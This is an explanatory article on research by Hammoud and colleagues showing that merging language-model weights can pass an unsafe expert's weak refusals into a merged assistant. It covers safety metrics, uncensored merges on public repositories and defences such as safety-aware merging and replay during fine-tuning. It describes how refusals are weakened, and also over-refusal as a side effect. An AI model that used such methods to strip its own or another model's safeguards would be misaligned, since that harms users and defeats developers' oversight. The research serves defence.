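# Hasan Abed Al Kader Hammoud on how model merging can undermine the safety alignment of language models

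## Who Hammoud is, what model merging does and how safety is measured

Hasan Abed Al Kader Hammoud is a machine-learning researcher whose work on AI safety concerns model merging, which combines the weights of several trained models into one model without training on the original data. A language model's weights are the numbers that determine what text it produces. Developers of chat models adjust these numbers so that the model refuses requests for help with things like violence and fraud, and merging changes them again. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues reported that if one of the original models answers harmful requests, the merged model can do so too, and they proposed a way to prevent this.

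Hammoud completed an engineering degree at the American University of Beirut in 2020. That year he joined King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia for a master's degree and a doctorate, working in the Image and Video Understanding Lab under Bernard Ghanem. His KAUST profile also lists research internships at the University of Oxford and Samsung Research UK, and a current post as Member of Technical Staff at OpenAI. He did the merging research during the Samsung internship. KAUST announced his dissertation defence for 16 June 2026 but still listed him as a Ph.D. student in August 2026, and I could not confirm whether he has received the doctorate.

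The dissertation, *The Three Pillars of Practical Machine Learning*, starts from the observation that large models are still hard to use in practice. Its three themes are adaptation to changing conditions, efficiency when resources are short, and trustworthiness. Hammoud's papers on continual learning (training one model on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones) and on cheaper training data cover the first two. The merging paper is the only work that the thesis abstract places under trustworthiness.

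### Combining models by arithmetic

A language model is usually pre-trained on a very large body of general text, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Fine-tuning on conversations that include refusals produces a general-purpose assistant, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI, or Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. A model becomes an expert model when the examples come from one field. Hammoud and colleagues worked with three expert models: OpenBioLLM for biology and medicine, MAmmoTH for science and mathematics, and WizardMath for mathematics alone. All five models named here date from 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion weights.

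Someone who wants one model that is good at both chemistry and mathematics could fine-tune a single model on both subjects. That takes a lot of computing and both sets of training data, which the makers of a public model may not have released. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) gives the resources needed for joint training as its reason for seeking an alternative. Another option is to keep two expert models and combine their answers, but this requires running both for every question. Merging the experts avoids joint training, and the merged model takes no more computing to run than any one of the models that went into it (Song and Zheng, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2026).

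The arithmetic comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They compared a pre-trained model with its fine-tuned version, subtracted the old value of each weight from the new one, and named the resulting list of differences a task vector. Hammoud and colleagues use the same construction with a different starting point. They subtract the weights of a base model, the model to which the differences will afterwards be added, and in their experiments the base model is a general-purpose assistant that already refuses harmful requests. So

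task vector = expert model − base model

merged model = base model + sum of (task weight × task vector)

with one task vector, and one task weight, for each expert.

If one of the billions of weights is 1.0 in the base model and 1.6 in a biology expert, the task vector has the entry 0.6 at that position. With a task weight of 0.5, the merged model gets 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. A task weight of 0 would leave the base model unchanged, and a task weight of 1 would reproduce the expert exactly. A mathematics expert in which the same weight is 0.6 has the entry −0.4. Adding it to the merge with a task weight of 0.5 lowers the merged value by 0.2, to 1.1. The two experts shift this weight in opposite directions, and the merged value matches neither expert's.

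A task vector measured from the assistant records every difference between the assistant and the expert, including any lack of safety training in the expert. The expert may lack this training because its makers started from the plain pre-trained model, before anyone taught it to refuse. Suppose the weight in the example was 0.8 after pre-training. The assistant's fine-tuning, which included learning to refuse, raised it by 0.2, to 1.0. The expert's separate fine-tuning raised it by 0.8, to 1.6. The task vector entry of 0.6 is therefore the expert's change of 0.8 minus the assistant's change of 0.2. Adding half of this entry to the assistant's weight adds half of the expert's change and removes half of the assistant's, which gives 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3. Removing half of the assistant's change need not remove half of its refusals, because behaviour does not change in strict proportion to the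 weights.

Ilharco and colleagues showed that a task vector can carry behavior as well as knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on internet comments with high toxicity scores, then used a classifier to check a thousand of its outputs. The classifier rated 57% of them toxic, against 4.8% for the original model. When they subtracted the task vector from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the drop was not simply the result of disturbing the weights. The toxic model also predicted ordinary encyclopedia text about as well as the original did (a perplexity, or measure of prediction error, of 16.6 against 16.4), so a developer who tested only general language ability would not have detected the problem.

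How much skill a merged model keeps depends on how many models go into it. Ilharco and colleagues tried every combination of eight image-recognition tasks and scored each merged model against the specialists it replaced. Pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, while the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* describes the usual goal as a merged model that matches each specialist at its own task, which these merges approached but did not reach. Performance also depends heavily on the task weights. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing* (2025) allows them to be any real numbers, including negative ones, and Ilharco and colleagues chose theirs by testing values on held-out examples of the same tasks. A developer who chooses weights this way compares candidates on tasks such as biology or mathematics, and does not take refusals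 into account unless someone adds a test for them.

It is not obvious that adding and averaging weights should work at all, and for networks trained separately from scratch it usually fails badly. The units inside a network can change places without any effect on what the network computes, so the twelfth unit in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth in another, and their average is meaningless. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model escape this problem, because each unit keeps roughly the role it had in their common ancestor. Such models also tend to lie close together. For the plain average of two models, Song and Zheng give the bound

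loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L / 8) × (distance between the models)²

where loss is a measure of error on some set of examples and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance cuts the permitted damage to a quarter.

The bound compares the merged model with the average of its parents, so closeness in weight space protects what the parents have in common. This is reassuring for someone merging two competent models, but much less so for safety. If the examples are harmful questions paired with refusals, and one parent has a low error on them and the other a high one, the bound allows the merged model's error to be halfway between the two, even when the distance term is tiny.

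Hammoud and colleagues tested three common refinements of the basic recipe. TIES keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, chooses whether each weight should go up or down, and combines the entries that agree with that direction. DARE sets a random share of each task vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. SLERP moves from one model's weights to another's along an arc instead of a straight line, and can merge only two models at a time. TIES and DARE are mainly meant to reduce the conflict described above, where two experts change the same weight in opposite directions. All three methods use only the values of the weights, with no information about which weights affect refusal.

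### What the safety score counts

Hammoud and colleagues define safety alignment broadly, as a model's ability to give responses that are safe, ethical and in keeping with human values. Their measurement is narrower. They take 1,733 unsafe prompts from the test portion of BeaverTails30K, a public set of questions and answers with labels for harmfulness, and collect each model's replies. LLaMA-Guard-2 then sorts the replies. It is a guard model, that is, a language model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The percentage of replies with the label "safe" is the figure that the 2024 paper reports as "alignment". Safe-response rate is a more literal name for it:

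safe-response rate = 100 × (replies judged safe ÷ 1,733)

Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 91.5 by this measure, so about 147 of its replies were labeled "unsafe". Each reply changes the score by roughly 0.06 of a point. Elsewhere the paper lists the same model at 91.6 and 91.9, and it does not explain this spread of about seven replies. Differences of half a point between two merged models therefore deserve little weight.

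The paper treats a safe reply and a refusal as the same thing. With these prompts they usually are, but a reply can be safe without being a refusal. For example, a model asked about poisoning someone might urge the user to call a crisis line. If a bad merge leaves a model producing incoherent text, its replies may also be safe, because they contain no instructions anyone could follow. The guard model also labels some safe replies unsafe and some unsafe replies safe, and Hammoud and colleagues report no check of its labels against human judgement. An unsafe reply counts the same in every BeaverTails category, from controversial political topics to terrorism, so the rate does not reflect degrees of harm.

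When Hammoud and colleagues call a model "misaligned", they mean that it too often gives unsafe answers to openly harmful questions. In discussions of AI safety, "alignment" has a wider meaning and generally concerns whether a system is trying to do what its developers and users intend. The safe-response rate does not measure this. A model could refuse all 1,733 prompts and still deceive its user about whether a piece of code works, or comply with a harmful request disguised as fiction. An uncensored model, one that somebody has deliberately fine-tuned not to refuse, will score badly without having any hidden aim, because it does what the user asks even when the request is harmful.

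The safe-response rate does not measure helpfulness. Every prompt in the test is unsafe, so the rate does not reflect over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. A useless model that answered every message by saying it was sorry but could not help would score 100, above the 97.9 that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct achieves.

Hammoud and colleagues also report accuracy on questions from the experts' fields, but this score may not reveal whether a merged model refuses too readily. The questions are multiple-choice or two-way, and LM Harness, the software the team used, ordinarily scores such questions by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options. The model never has to write a reply, so one that had become far too quick to refuse in conversation could still score well on accuracy. A direct test would count refusals of harmless questions that merely sound alarming,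 such as which household cleaners one must never mix. The 2024 paper contains no such count.

This gap affects the paper's remedy more than its finding that merging can reduce safety. When a merge lowers the safe-response rate, the guard model has flagged more replies as unsafe, which excessive caution cannot cause. But a remedy could raise the rate by making the merged model better at recognising harmful requests or only by making it more inclined to refuse, and the score would be the same.

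## How an unsafe model affects a merged model

The argument of the 2024 merging paper, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, has four premises. Expert models are often less safe than general-purpose assistants. Merging passes on an expert's weak refusals along with its skill. Developers who choose task weights only by accuracy in the expert's field will not notice the loss of safety. Finally, people who merge public models often publish the result without checking its safety. Hammoud and colleagues give some evidence for each premise, but very little for the last.

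Most of their numbers are safe-response rates from 2024, for models with seven or eight billion weights.

### Expert models refuse less often

All three experts in the study were less safe than both assistants. WizardMath scored 80.0 for safety, MAmmoTH 64.8 and OpenBioLLM 48.3, while both assistants scored above 90. OpenBioLLM, the biology model, gave unsafe replies to more than half of the harmful prompts. Three experts are a small sample, and some public models are safer. Hammoud and colleagues tested several community models for a separate case, and two scored 93.0 and 92.7, slightly above Mistral's assistant.

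An expert model can stop refusing harmful requests without anyone intending it. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google assistant, on about 9,000 medical prompts to grade how harmful each one was. Although this looks like a safety task, the share of disguised harmful requests that the model refused fell from 28.7% to 0.8%. The new model may have graded the requests instead of answering them, so the drop does not prove that it gave more dangerous help. But it does show that narrow training can make a model refuse less often.

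### What the merged model inherits

Hammoud and colleagues merged expert models into assistants with TIES, SLERP and DARE-TIES. They chose the task weights in two ways. The first was a grid search over a fixed list of settings. For a two-model TIES merge, for example, it tried nine combinations of task weight and share of entries kept. The second was EvoMM, an evolutionary search that scored candidates on domain questions and answers that the expert models had generated. The team also ran LM-Cocktail, which sets each model's weight from its error on the same kind of data. None of these runs used safety data, and the team reported the merges with the best domain accuracy.

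| Merge | Mistral + MAmmoTH | LLaMA-3 + OpenBioLLM | Mistral + WizardMath + MAmmoTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 91.5 / 64.8 | 97.9 / 48.3 | 91.6 / 80.0 / 65.0 |
| Parents' mean | 78.2 | 73.1 | 78.9 |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7 | 89.3 | 76.5 |
| TIES, EvoMM | 61.6 | 79.8 | 49.1 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | 72.9 | 89.3 | 72.8 |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM | 60.6 | 80.1 | 48.3 |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1 | 82.3 | two models only |
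| SLERP, EvoMM | 71.9 | 86.0 | two models only |
| LM-Cocktail | 72.5 | 92.6 | 62.3 |

All 19 merged models are less safe than the assistant that went into them, so the claim that unsafe behaviour transfers holds throughout the paper's results. The amount that transfers varies, however. Under TIES with grid search, merging Mistral with MAmmoTH gave a safety score of 72.7, about five points below the two models' mean. Merging LLaMA-3 with OpenBioLLM gave 89.3, about 16 points above their mean, although OpenBioLLM is the least safe model in the study. If the damage were proportional to how unsafe the added model was, the LLaMA-3 merge should have lost more safety.

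Even a safety score of 89.3 is a serious loss for anyone relying on LLaMA-3's refusals. LLaMA-3 gave about 36 unsafe replies to the 1,733 prompts, and the merged model gave about 185, roughly five times as many.

The gap between the pairs may exist because the most accurate LLaMA-3 merge used only a small amount of OpenBioLLM. The paper does not list the task weights selected in each search, so readers cannot tell whether LLaMA-3's refusals are more robust than Mistral's or whether the selected merge just changed them less.

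The size of the task vectors may also matter. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of their Gemma assistant on about 262,000 examples to refuse disguised harmful requests, and it then refused such requests 88.0% of the time. They merged this model with the harm-grading one at equal weights, using plain averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. The merged models refused between 81% and 85% of the harmful requests, although the harm-grading model had refused almost none. But they nearly lost the ability to grade harm. The grading model had picked the right level out of four 77.0% of the time, while no merged model managed more than 12.9%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

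The cautious parent dominated the merge. Choudhary and colleagues found that the refusal model's task vector was four to five times larger than the other model's in every layer of the network. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not generally move the weights in opposite directions. TIES is designed to favour large entries, and where the two models' changes did go in opposite directions, it chose the refusal model's direction 73.5% of the time.

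To check whether the amount of training data explained this, the team retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Grading stayed at 10.5% or lower under three of the methods. Under DARE-TIES it recovered slightly, to 20.0%, while the refusal rate fell to 29.2%. This fits the idea that the amount of data matters, but the retrained model also refused less often on its own (77.0%), and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also covers only one model with a billion weights and one pair of skills.

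In the 2024 merges, the refusal behavior came from the base model instead. A large expert vector might remove more of this behavior than a small one, but Hammoud and colleagues do not report the sizes of their vectors.

Choudhary and colleagues also found that their merged models refused between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts in the main experiment, compared with 7% for the original assistant. A merged model can therefore keep a high refusal rate and still be worse at identifying which requests to refuse.

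When both parents are safe, ordinary merging seems to do little harm. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports ten pairwise merges from a pool of five models, and plain harmful requests almost never succeeded against the merged models. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues report that two LLaMA-2 models gave harmful replies to 3.1% and 8.1% of harmful prompts, and their merge to 1.9%. For two Mistral models the figures were 25.0% and 21.9%, with 24.0% after merging. These results support the 2024 paper's diagnosis. Averaging two models' weights does not by itself weaken refusals that both models have, so the losses in the table probably come mostly from the unsafe experts.

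### Choosing task weights by accuracy alone

Four of the seven LLaMA-3 and OpenBioLLM merges had the same average accuracy on biology and medicine, 74.1%, but their safe-response rates were 82.3%, 89.3%, 89.3% and 92.6%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to choose the safest of the four over the least safe, which gave more than twice as many unsafe replies. This is the best evidence in the paper that developers can't detect lost refusals from an accuracy score.

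The worst results came from the three-model merge. With EvoMM and domain data alone, TIES produced a model that scored 49.1 on safety, well below MAmmoTH, the least safe parent, at 65.0. EvoMM's task weights were worse on every measure than those found by grid search. The grid-search merge of the same three models scored 76.5 on safety and was also more accurate, with 59.2% against 56.2% on a set of science questions and 74.8% against 73.2% on a test of common sense.

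The quality of the domain data partly determines how safe the merged model is. In the LLaMA-3 and OpenBioLLM merge, Hammoud and colleagues replaced the generated questions with real ones from the validation sets of the biology benchmarks. Although the data still contained no harmful questions, the safe-response rate under TIES and EvoMM rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, and accuracy rose from 73.2% to 73.8%.

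Several of the least safe merges in the paper were no more accurate than safer ones, and some were less accurate. These results show much less of a trade-off between safety and domain accuracy than the paper implies by describing it as inherent. The problem is therefore easier to solve, since a developer who measured safety could often have picked a safer merge without losing accuracy. The figure of 49.1 is also the result of a poor search, and a developer with good validation data should expect a smaller loss.

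### Unchecked merges on public repositories

Hammoud and colleagues say that users of open models have a "widespread habit" of merging them without considering safety and uploading the results to sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. They see a significant risk that highly unsafe models will spread this way.

Hammoud and his colleagues use the example of mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, which a Hugging Face user had made from seven other models with DARE. It had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. They ran the same safety test on it and its parents. The parents scored 93.0, 92.7, 91.9, 79.2, 62.3, 61.8 and 61.8. The merged model scored 53.0, answering about 150 more of the 1,733 harmful prompts unsafely than either of its lowest-scoring parents. It was not consistently better than its parents at other tasks either.

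The case shows that a popular public merge can be less safe than any of its parent models. It does not show that one unsafe model can make a merge of otherwise safe models unsafe, because three of the seven parents already had safety scores in the low 60s. To isolate one parent's effect, the merge would have to be repeated with each of the less safe parents removed in turn, and the paper reports no such test.

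Hammoud and colleagues recommend that developers always assess the safety of every model before merging. This would have caught the three weak parents here, but it would not have predicted the merged model's score of 53.0, since nothing in the parents' results suggested a score below 61.8. The paper also recommends safety checks before deployment, which would have revealed the full drop. Another reason to test the merged model itself is that, according to Li and colleagues, tampered models can pass safety tests individually and still form an unsafe merge.

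*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counts 14,455 merged models on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026. They make up about 2% of the 685,139 models in its family trees, which also include 243,502 fine-tuned models. The true number of merged models is probably higher, because the count depends on uploaders naming the models they started from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models specify a parent.

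Merged models also attract attention out of proportion to their number. Horwitz and colleagues measured a model's influence by the downloads of its descendants. They found that merged language models had 30% more influence on average than their unmerged siblings, but caution that merging may not be the cause. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top ranks of public leaderboards. A weakness in a popular merged model can therefore reach many later models.

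The people who make these merges often know little about the models they combine. According to *Model Merging* (2026), combining public fine-tuned models is by far the most common form of merging in the open-source community, and people often do it without access to the training data. Without that data, they cannot check whether it included refusals. Documentation may not help much. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that a third had no model card, the page that describes a model and its risks. The cards of derived models were about half as long as those of their parents. Horwitz and colleagues reported that over 60% of models had no card and that fewer than 15% gave even an accuracy score.

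Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that attach to a larger model, may also be incompatible with the model they are supposed to fit. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), only 6 of 80 randomly chosen adapters passed a compatibility check. The most common fault was that the adapter belonged to a different model. The check did not cover safety.

None of these studies counted how many people test a merge for safety before they publish it. The claim that people commonly skip this testing is plausible given how poor the documentation is, but it rests on the 2024 team's own observation and one example.

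Some people merge models to get fewer refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 Hugging Face repositories from January 2024 to March 2026 connected to deliberate removal of safeguards. Most were compressed copies of existing uncensored models, and only 547 (4.4%) were merges. The search relied largely on keywords and known producers of such models, so it would probably miss a merge like the 2024 example, whose name doesn't indicate what it will answer.

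### The safety-floor argument

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that one common kind of merge adds no new risk to the community, even though it can make an assistant less safe. They blended an assistant with the pre-trained model it came from, because fine-tuning had made the assistant overconfident in its answers. Blending brings back some of the pre-trained model's behaviour, including its lack of safety training. But anyone can already download the pre-trained model, which they call a "safety floor" because the merge is at least as safe as that model.

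This argument is a good answer to a worry about determined misuse, because someone who wants a model that never refuses does not have to wait for a careless merge. It is much less useful to a company that gives customers a merged assistant and expects it to refuse as the original did. For that company, the relevant comparison is with the original assistant, and the safety losses relative to it were large. On a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, the Gemma-3-12B assistant scored 86.4, the pre-trained model scored 43.2, and a blend with only 10% of the pre-trained model scored 58.2. Blending in that 10% removed about two-thirds of the difference between the assistant and the pre-trained model. The test measures toxicity, not compliance with harmful requests, so the fall in refusals could be larger or smaller.

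Hu and colleagues' own results also do not support the claim that a merged model is always at least as safe as the pre-trained model. The pre-trained Qwen-2.5-7B scored 60.3 on the toxicity test, while all nine of its merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3, though these gaps are small and may be noise.

A merged model can also be more useful to a wrongdoer than a pre-trained model that is equally likely to comply with harmful requests, because pre-trained models are poor at following instructions. On a test of explicit instructions, such as writing a reply of a given length, the pre-trained Gemma scored 19.4% and the assistant scored 77.1%. The blend with 10% of the pre-trained model scored 76.2%, so it kept nearly all of the assistant's ability to follow instructions while losing much of its safety score, a combination that neither parent model had.

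The argument covers only merges between an assistant and its own pre-trained model. Other merges can score below even their least safe parent, as the three-model merge that scored 49.1 and the public one that scored 53.0 both did. Hu and colleagues do not extend the argument to merges in general, and they urge developers to run rigorous safety tests on any merge they choose.

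## Treating safety as a skill to preserve when weights change

The unsafe merges described above came from searches that measured only domain accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues' safety-aware merging treats refusing harmful requests as one more skill, like biology or mathematics. It uses examples of both refusals and domain tasks to choose the task weights, which control how much of each expert goes into the merge. Because the method adjusts only these few weights and doesn't train the models further, it can preserve refusals that one of the models already gives but cannot teach new ones.

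### Generating the safety and domain data

Hammoud and colleagues generated harmful questions with Dolphin-2.9, an uncensored version of LLaMA-3-8B, because a model with safety training may decline to write them. Their prompt lists 14 topics, including self-harm, financial crime and terrorism. They put each question to every model in the merge and used LLaMA-Guard-2 to find the refusals. If several models refused, the team picked one refusal at random. They discarded questions that no model refused, so the safety data contain only questions that at least one of the models already refuses.

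For the domain data, each expert model generates questions in its own field and answers them. The prompt includes three sample questions from the validation sets of the relevant benchmarks, so the process uses some outside data. Hammoud and colleagues report no check of the answers, so an expert's mistakes can enter the data as correct answers. The safety and domain datasets each contain 1,000 pairs of questions and replies.

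### Choosing the task weights

EvoMM, the evolutionary search, works in rounds. In each round, it draws several candidate sets of task weights at random, builds a merged model from each set and scores the model. The next round draws new candidates close to the best ones so far. The search also adjusts settings of the merging method, such as the share of entries that TIES keeps. The number of candidates per round depends on how many values the search has to set. For two values, the team's formula gives six candidates. One search took about 45 minutes on four A100 graphics processors.

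In safety-aware merging, the score that EvoMM tries to maximise is

score = −(error on safety data) − α × (error on domain data)

The error is high when the merged model assigns a low probability to the words of the reference reply, which is a refusal for the safety data and the expert's answer for the domain data. The number α sets the importance of domain knowledge relative to safety. Hammoud and colleagues used α = 0.3, so cutting the safety error by 0.3 counts as much as cutting the domain error by 1.

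Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed *LM-Cocktail*, which needs no search, to repair models that had lost general abilities during fine-tuning. In one test, fine-tuning a LLaMA-2 assistant to classify news articles raised its accuracy on that task from 40.8% to 94.4%, but its average score on 29 other tasks fell from 46.8 to 38.6. An equal blend of the fine-tuned model and the original kept the news accuracy at almost exactly 94.4% and raised the average on the other tasks to 47.7.

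For merges of several existing models, LM-Cocktail measures each model's error (its loss) on a few examples and gives the models with lower losses a larger share of the blend:

share of model i = exp(−loss of i) ÷ sum of exp(−loss) over all models

This formula, called a softmax, makes the shares positive and ensures they add up to 1. The shares multiply the models' full weights instead of their task vectors.

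Suppose, as an invented example, that a general-purpose model has a loss of 1.2 on the domain data and an expert has a loss of 0.8. The general model's share is exp(−1.2) ÷ (exp(−1.2) + exp(−0.8)), or 0.40. If we then add an equal amount of safety data, the general model has a loss of 0.4 on it, and the expert, which rarely refuses, has a loss of 2.0. The average losses become 0.8 and 1.4, and the general model's share rises to 0.65.

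The expert still supplies 35% of the blend in this example, although it is much worse on the safety data. Xiao and colleagues' original formula divides the losses by an adjustable "temperature", and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between models. At a temperature of 0.5, the general model's share would be 77%. Hammoud and colleagues leave the temperature out of their version.

LM-Cocktail takes little compute because it tests each model separately, but this also means it cannot detect when a merged model behaves worse than the models it was made from. EvoMM is slower because it builds and tests the merged models, so it measures the behavior of the model the developer will use.

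### How much safety the method preserves

The most striking gain comes from merging LLaMA-3 with OpenBioLLM using DARE-TIES and EvoMM. Adding safety data raised the safe-response rate from 80.1% to 96.1%, while accuracy on biology and medicine stayed at 73.8%. On the 1,733 test prompts, unsafe replies fell from about 345 to about 68, compared with about 36 for LLaMA-3 alone.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because EvoMM without safety data often did worse than a simple grid search. The table compares each safety-aware merge with the safest merge the team made by the same method without safety data, with the gain in brackets.

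| Safety-aware merge | Mistral + MAmmoTH | LLaMA-3 + OpenBioLLM | Mistral + WizardMath + MAmmoTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 91.5 | 97.9 | 91.6 |
| TIES, EvoMM | 78.1 (+5.4) | 96.0 (+6.7) | 76.6 (+0.1) |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM | 78.3 (+5.4) | 96.1 (+6.8) | 81.1 (+8.3) |
| SLERP, EvoMM | 77.6 (+2.5) | 90.7 (+4.7) | two models only |
| LM-Cocktail | 74.4 (+1.9) | 94.1 (+1.5) | 65.3 (+3.0) |

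Safety data helped in all 11 cases, and accuracy changed little. But the gains were mostly between two and seven points, well below the 16 points in the headline example. With three models, TIES beat grid search by 0.1 points, or about two replies. LM-Cocktail scored 65.3 on the same three models, about the same as MAmmoTH, the least safe of them.

The method also preserves much less safety for Mistral than for LLaMA-3. The study's safest merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored 78.3, which means about 376 unsafe replies compared with Mistral's 147. A developer who needs Mistral's original refusals could not use this merge.

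Hammoud and colleagues did not try the simplest alternative, running the same grid search and picking a setting by safety as well as accuracy. For a two-model TIES merge, this would mean checking nine models. The results therefore show that measuring safety helps, but not how much of the gain requires an evolutionary search.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The team varied the settings on one merge, LLaMA-3 with OpenBioLLM under TIES and EvoMM. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the safe-response rate from 96.0 to 88.9 without improving accuracy, which went from 73.6% to 73.4%. Even α = 0, which ignores the domain data, gave competitive accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that several merges of these two models had the same accuracy but very different safety scores.

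With 200, 500 and 1,000 examples in each data set, the safe-response rates were 95.6%, 93.0% and 96.0%. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that sample size matters for safety and choose 1,000. But the figures show little trend, since 200 examples did nearly as well as 1,000 and better than 500. The rates more likely differ because the search draws its candidates at random and so gives somewhat different results each time. The paper reports no repeated runs. If two similar searches can differ by three points, the smaller gains in the table could be partly luck, although luck alone would be unlikely to produce 11 gains out of 11.

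Varying the number of search steps gave a similar pattern, with safety at 95.7 after 50 steps, 96.0 after 100, 97.3 after 200 and 96.3 after 300. Replacing the generated data with real questions from public data sets gave 96.2, so the synthetic data seem good enough for this pair. The team chose its values for α and sample size from these experiments, and the same merge appears among the main results, so the Mistral merges are a more independent test of the settings.

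### Weak points in the method

LLaMA-Guard-2 selects the refusals and grades the finished model. If it misclassifies a type of harmful reply as safe, such replies can enter the safety data, the search can favour merges that produce them, and they will count as successes in the final score. The harmful questions used in the search also cover the same 14 categories as the BeaverTails test. The danger is limited, because a search that sets only a few numbers can do little to fit a guard model's mistakes. Grading the merged models with a second guard model would have been an easy way to check for this problem.

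The lack of any over-refusal test is more serious. The search rewards a merged model for assigning high probability to refusals. The domain data work against this by rewarding answers to biology or mathematics questions. But ordinary exam questions seldom sound dangerous, so they do little to prevent the model from refusing a nurse's question about lethal doses. They do even less when α is low.

Hammoud and colleagues also acknowledge that at least one model in the merge must already be well aligned, and that all the models must share an architecture and a chat template, the format that marks who is speaking in a conversation. An aligned model is needed because the refusals in the safety data come from the models being merged. If none of them refuses a question, the data will contain no refusal for it.

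### Other ways to merge without losing refusals

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, add the expert's and the assistant's changes to the pre-trained model at full strength. This raised a medical model's safe-response rate from 67.8 to 99.7 with almost no loss of medical accuracy. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average an assistant with its fine-tuned version. For a medical LLaMA-3, this cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 30.1% to 0.3%. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, blend in a safety-tuned model only at the layers where fine-tuning has moved away from safe behaviour. This reduced harmful replies from a mathematics-tuned LLaMA-3.1 from 28.3% to 8.8%.

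The first two methods need no safety data. Hammoud and colleagues' merges may have needed it partly because, as explained earlier, their task vectors also subtract some of the assistant's safety training. Thakkar and colleagues measure both sets of changes from the pre-trained model, so their sum keeps all of the assistant's changes. In the single-weight example from the first section, their merge gives 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.8. But the expert's changes can still interfere with refusals. When the team tried the method on a Qwen mathematics model, both its safety and its mathematics got worse.

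Farn and colleagues solve an easier problem because their expert was derived directly from the assistant, so averaging the two moves the expert partway back toward the assistant. Their result also depends on the test and the merging method. On a second set of harmful requests, the medical model's attack success rate was 4.1% with plain averaging but 23.4% with DARE. People who merge public experts may not have versions derived from the assistant, and safety-aware merging doesn't require them.

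SafeMERGE uses safety data to fine-tune the safe model that it blends in. Djuhera and colleagues also graded their results with a second guard model and found the same trends, a check that the 2024 paper lacks.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Hammoud returned to the problem as a co-author of *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill when it is trained on something new. It considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. Learning to refuse is the first task, and learning from the customer's data is the second. This allowed the team to borrow methods from continual learning, a field in which Hammoud had worked before.

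They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. After standard fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe replies to 66.0% of harmful prompts. The paper calls this figure the attack success rate, although the prompts are mostly direct requests. The rate was 46.4% after fine-tuning on programming and only 6.2% after fine-tuning on film reviews.

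MagMax, one of the methods they tested, is a form of merging. It measures how far each weight has moved from the original pre-trained model after each stage of training, keeps the larger of the two changes, and adds a scaled version of the result to the pre-trained model. On GSM8K this reduced attack success to 16.0%. Like TIES, MagMax selects changes by size, so it may discard a small change that matters for refusals.

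Dark Experience Replay (DER) did far better, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. It keeps a small store of safety examples together with the outputs that the model gave before the customer's fine-tuning. During fine-tuning it minimises

error on the customer's data + λ × (change in outputs on the stored examples)²

where λ sets how strongly the method resists changes to the old behaviour. The store held 250 examples for GSM8K, or 5% of the size of the customer's data. The share of mathematics problems solved was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% after standard fine-tuning and 22.8% with MagMax. DER also held up when the team replaced 30% of the customer's data with harmful examples. Attack success was then 4.8%, against 84.8% for standard fine-tuning.

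This paper also tests for over-refusal. When 10% of the GSM8K training data were harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after standard fine-tuning. The standard model is a poor benchmark because it had almost stopped refusing prompts of any kind. Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the model before the customer's fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal DER caused and how much it preserved from the original safety training. A model trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that stores no safety examples, refused only 3.0% of the harmless prompts and had an attack success rate of 2.7%, but that rate rose to 55.6% when the harmful share of the data reached 20%.

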